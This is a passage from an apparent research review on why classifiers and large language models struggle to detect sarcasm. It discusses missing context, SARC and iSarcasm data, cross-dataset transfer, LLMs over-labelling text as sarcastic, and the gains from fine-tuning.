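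Write x for the text, c for the circumstances in which someone posts it, and y for the label. A classifier that reads only the text can at best learn an average over the circumstances:

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|x, c) · p(c|x)

Suppose 1,000 people post the tweet, 950 who enjoyed the signing and 50 who were insulted. The classifier has to give all 1,000 the same answer. Its best choice is "sincere", which is wrong 50 times. Training on a million such tweets would only help it estimate the 5% sarcasm rate more precisely, and a larger model would make the same 50 mistakes. If the input also included what happened at the signing, a classifier could get every case right.

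If 600 of the 1,000 people in a test set had been insulted, the best answer to the same text would become "sarcastic". As with "Great job", this concept shift occurs only because the input leaves out the circumstances.

The tweet's words and grammar are ordinary, so a detector that looks for improbable text is unlikely to flag it. A model could also interpret the "not" in "did not disappoint" correctly and still misread the tweet.

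### How common sarcasm is

Reddit users often put "/s" at the end of a sarcastic comment. Khodak and colleagues used this marker to build SARC, a collection of 533 million comments from 2009 to 2017. They kept only comments by people who had already used the marker, so that its absence would suggest a comment was not sarcastic. About 1.3 million comments, or 0.25%, had the marker.

Most sarcasm goes unmarked even among these users. Khodak and colleagues read 500 unmarked comments with their surrounding conversations and found that ten (2.0%) were clearly sarcastic. With so few, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. At 2.0%, unmarked sarcastic comments outnumber marked ones by about eight to one, and sarcasm makes up a little over 2% of all comments. The real rate on Reddit is probably higher, because the researchers removed replies to sarcastic comments, and those replies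 often continue the joke without a marker.

Arguments contain more sarcasm. Khodak and colleagues cite a rate of 12% for the Internet Argument Corpus, a collection of posts from debate sites. Hossain and colleagues found negation in 23% to 30% of sentences in general English. The first rate is per post and the second per sentence, but sarcasm is clearly much less frequent than negation.

Sarcasm is still plentiful in absolute terms. A rate of 2% would give SARC over ten million sarcastic comments, so pretraining on Reddit exposes a model to a great many. The comments marked "/s" should be especially informative, because a model that predicts the next word also has to predict the marker. An unmarked comment is less informative, unless a reply shows how someone took the remark.

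People seem to mark their sarcasm when readers lack context. In a sample from July 2014, 0.927% of Reddit authors did so, compared with 0.002% of Twitter authors. Khodak and colleagues suggest that Reddit users, who are mostly anonymous, can't count on readers knowing them well enough to tell when they're being sarcastic.

### Who decides what is sarcastic

Researchers usually label sarcasm using either tags such as #sarcasm or the judgments of people who read the texts afterwards. The two methods often disagree. Oprea and Magdy checked an older Twitter dataset and found that annotators who read the tweets with the tags removed had labelled 58% of the tagged tweets as not sarcastic.

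For iSarcasm, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users to label their own tweets. Each person supplied one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones, explained why the first was sarcastic, and rephrased it sincerely. After quality checks, the dataset had 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets. None of the sarcastic tweets contained a sarcasm hashtag, so a search for those tags would have missed them all.

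Three outside readers then labelled each tweet in a test sample. By majority vote, they missed 26 of the 87 tweets meant sarcastically. They also judged 50 sincere tweets to be sarcastic, almost half of the tweets they gave that label.

The table compares these readers with three detectors that had done well on earlier datasets. The F-score combines precision (the share of texts labelled sarcastic that really are) with recall (the share of sarcastic texts found).

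| Detector | F-score on earlier datasets | F-score on iSarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| MIARN | 0.712 and 0.874 | 0.364 |
| 3CNN | 0.675 and 0.788 | 0.286 |
| Dense-LSTM | 0.666 | 0.318 |
| Outside readers | not tested | 0.616 |

The fall from 0.874 to 0.364 is partly due to the lower share of sarcasm in iSarcasm, because F-scores depend heavily on how common sarcasm is in the test set. A program that called every text sarcastic would score 0.67 if half of them were, but only about 0.3 on iSarcasm, where fewer than a fifth are. The detectors still perform poorly, since the best of them barely beats that program. The readers' score of 0.616 means that the tweets contain clues the detectors missed, but also that outsiders can't reliably tell what the authors intended.

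### Training on one kind of sarcasm and testing on another

The most direct evidence on distribution shift comes from Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT) on one sarcasm dataset at a time and tested each model on all of them. The datasets were:

- Sarcasm Corpus V2, from debate forums, where the sarcasm is mostly aggressive.
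- MUStARD, from television comedies such as *Friends*.
- iSarcasmEval, a later collection of tweets labelled by their authors, many of them self-deprecating.
- The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus (CSC), which Jang and Frassinelli made themselves. Participants read about an everyday situation, often one in which a friend called Steve was being silly or annoying, and typed what they would say to him. They then rated their own sarcasm, and several other people rated it too.

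These are BERT's F-scores without context, using the outside raters' labels for CSC. Each dataset had equal numbers of sarcastic and sincere texts for these tests, so random guessing would score about 0.50.

| Fine-tuned on | Debate forums | CSC | Television | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate forums | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| CSC | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Television | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
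| Tweets | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Sarcasm detection transfers much less well to new sources than ordinary sentiment classification does. The sarcasm model trained on debate forums was the best on its own source but no better than guessing on the other three. BERT Base lost only about four points when Hendrycks and colleagues moved it between two sets of film reviews.

Some of the loss comes from harder test sets, however. A model trained on tweets scored only 0.59 on tweets, so training on debate forums instead cost 0.14 there, not the 0.32 between the forum model's own two scores. The cost was 0.17 on television dialogue and 0.26 on CSC. (RoBERTa and DeBERTa show less about transfer from television, because both scored below 0.50 even on MUStARD itself. With 690 examples and the study's settings, each received only about 14 updates in training.)

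Jang and Frassinelli think this is because sarcasm comes in many styles and each dataset covers only a few. To check, they compared the vocabulary of two groups of sarcastic texts: those that BERT detected only when trained on the same source, and those detected only by models trained on other sources. In debate forums, the first group had more swearing and angry words. In CSC, it had more words of agreement, such as "yes", and more religious words, mostly from exclamations like "oh my god".

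Anger is a good clue to sarcasm in a debate forum but a poor one in a chat with Steve. The models had therefore learned source-specific shortcuts, which a benchmark like that of Hendrycks and colleagues can expose. The usual failure with "not" is different because it also occurs in familiar text.

The scores also depended on who labeled the text. On CSC, BERT scored 0.70 with the outside raters' labels and 0.67 with the authors' own, and the other two models showed the same small difference. Outside raters, like the model, must judge from the text alone, while an author's label can reflect a private intention.

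Jang and Frassinelli also trained BERT on all four datasets together. They report that this didn't help, because its average score of 0.71 was below the best single-dataset scores, but that seems too pessimistic. The four models trained on single datasets average about 0.72 when each is tested on its own source and the scores are weighted by dataset size. The pooled model nearly matched that average, while the specialised models mostly fell to around 0.50 on other sources. Varied training data seems to help with the kinds of sarcasm it covers, but the experiment didn't test whether it helps with other kinds.

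### Large language models that answer "sarcastic" too often

The models in those tests were small and fine-tuned. For *SarcasmBench*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024) prompted 11 larger models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, to label texts from six datasets as sarcastic or not. They concluded that large language models still did worse than smaller models fine-tuned on each dataset.

The F-scores of the large models and the fine-tuned models are hard to compare, because the former cover only the sarcastic class while the latter appear to average both classes. On one set of debate posts, Llama 2 labeled nearly every post sarcastic and had a higher F-score (73.9) than the fine-tuned RoBERTa, even though its accuracy was only 59.2% and RoBERTa's was 70.1%. Accuracy is a fairer measure on the two sets of debate posts, which are roughly half sarcastic. With two worked examples in the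 prompt, GPT-4 Turbo was 3.2 points more accurate than RoBERTa on one set and 6.2 points less accurate on the other.

Other models shared Llama 2's bias toward labelling text as sarcastic. Without examples, Llama 3 identified all the sarcastic tweets in iSarcasmEval, but its overall accuracy was only 13.4% because it also labelled almost all the sincere tweets as sarcastic. So a model asked directly about sarcasm may see it in sincere remarks, which is the opposite of taking sarcastic remarks literally. The wording of the question may lead the model to assume there is sarcasm to find.

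The same bias appears in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (Gole and Miranskyy, 2025), which tested 18 GPT and Llama 2 models, all released by 2023, on a balanced set of political comments from SARC. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model got 51% right, with an F-score of 0.67, almost exactly what a program would get by always answering "yes". GPT-4 got 70% right. After fine-tuning on about 10,000 labelled comments, the ordinary 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached 83.5%.

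Khodak and colleagues measured human accuracy on the same part of SARC at 83.0% for the average person and 85.0% for a majority vote of five. But those people saw two replies to the same conversation and chose the sarcastic one, which should be easier than judging each reply alone, as Llama 2 did. By this measure, the fine-tuned model did at least as well as an average reader. But it was trained on thousands of comments from a single forum, so the result doesn't show that it would recognise sarcasm elsewhere.

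More recent results are worse, though the task was harder. Chun and colleagues asked models to name a speaker's emotion, and the models were less than half as accurate as people, who scored 54%. The human score was low because people often disagreed. All three annotators chose the same emotion in only 14% of the scenarios. They all judged the programmer's teammate who said "Well, that went... great." to be sad, not angry. But when someone told an unreliable sibling that it was fine and they could make dinner again, one annotator chose sadness, one surprise and one joy.

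The annotators had a description of the situation and of the speakers' relationship but still disagreed, so many of these remarks have no single correct reading even with context. This disagreement limits the score a model can reach, because no model could match every annotator, but it can't explain why the models scored so far below humans.

### Context, examples and size

Context hardly helped in Jang and Frassinelli's tests, though it should help more than anything else if missing information is the main problem. Adding a description of the situation, or the preceding dialogue, raised scores on the same source by 0.01 to 0.03 and made no difference to transfer. They warn that this may be because they simply joined the context to the remark before fine-tuning.

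The context may also have been the wrong kind. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) compares systems that receive different combinations of text, video and sound. Adding the speaker's voice to text and video raised the F-score from 67.4 to 74.7 on a Chinese dataset and from 64.6 to 73.3 on an English one. Tone of voice evidently carries information that is missing from both the video and a transcript.

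Written comments lose information too. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tasks for language models, notes that many SARC comments make sense only with the image or article they responded to. To find comments that a reader could understand from the text alone, it kept only those of at least 100 characters that came with a reply, which left 679 of 64,666. The filter is crude and must have removed many clear comments, but a model tested on the full set often has to guess without seeing the image or article. Evaluations still leave out context. For example, the prompt in *Small Wins Big* (2026), a study of sarcasm in mixed Hindi and English, gives the model one sentence and nothing about who wrote it.

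Fine-tuning on labelled examples produced the largest gains. It raised Llama 2 from 51% to 83.5%, although the two figures come from different versions of the model, and part of the gain may come from no longer answering "yes" to everything. Putting a few examples in the prompt helped much less. Two examples similar to the test text raised GPT-4 Turbo's F-score on the iSarcasmEval tweets from 39.8 to 52.3, but its average over the six datasets rose only from 64.5 to 67.5, and with eight examples it was 64.3. Llama 3 got much worse with two examples. Chun and colleagues found that neither examples nor step-by-step reasoning made a meaningful difference. Reasoning had helped a great deal with negated questions because a model can work out the effect of "not" from the sentence itself, whereas it can't work out the events behind a sarcastic remark if the text leaves them out.

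The success of fine-tuning suggests that models lack the right kind of labelled examples, so rarity in the fine-tuning data is probably part of the cause. Models also transfer poorly between datasets, which suggests that much of what they learn from those examples is how people in one forum are sarcastic, and how often. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, describes a similar problem across varieties of English. Models adapted to varieties from countries where most people speak English natively did worse on varieties from countries such as India, and the loss was greatest for sarcasm.

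Larger models help, but less predictably. Gole and Miranskyy found that accuracy after fine-tuning rose with every increase in size within a model family. One would expect this if larger models learn more from the same rare examples. Size mattered less across families. The fine-tuned GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got 81%, slightly below a Llama 2 model less than a tenth as large. New releases of the same GPT model sometimes did worse than old ones.

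A minimal pair for sarcasm would separate these causes better. A researcher could keep the remark identical and change only the situation, for example by giving a model the book-signing tweet once after an insult and once after a pleasant evening. The wording would then be no help, and a model that gave the same answer both times would have failed to use the context. SARC's paired test instead uses one conversation with two different replies, so a classifier can succeed by spotting sarcastic wording.
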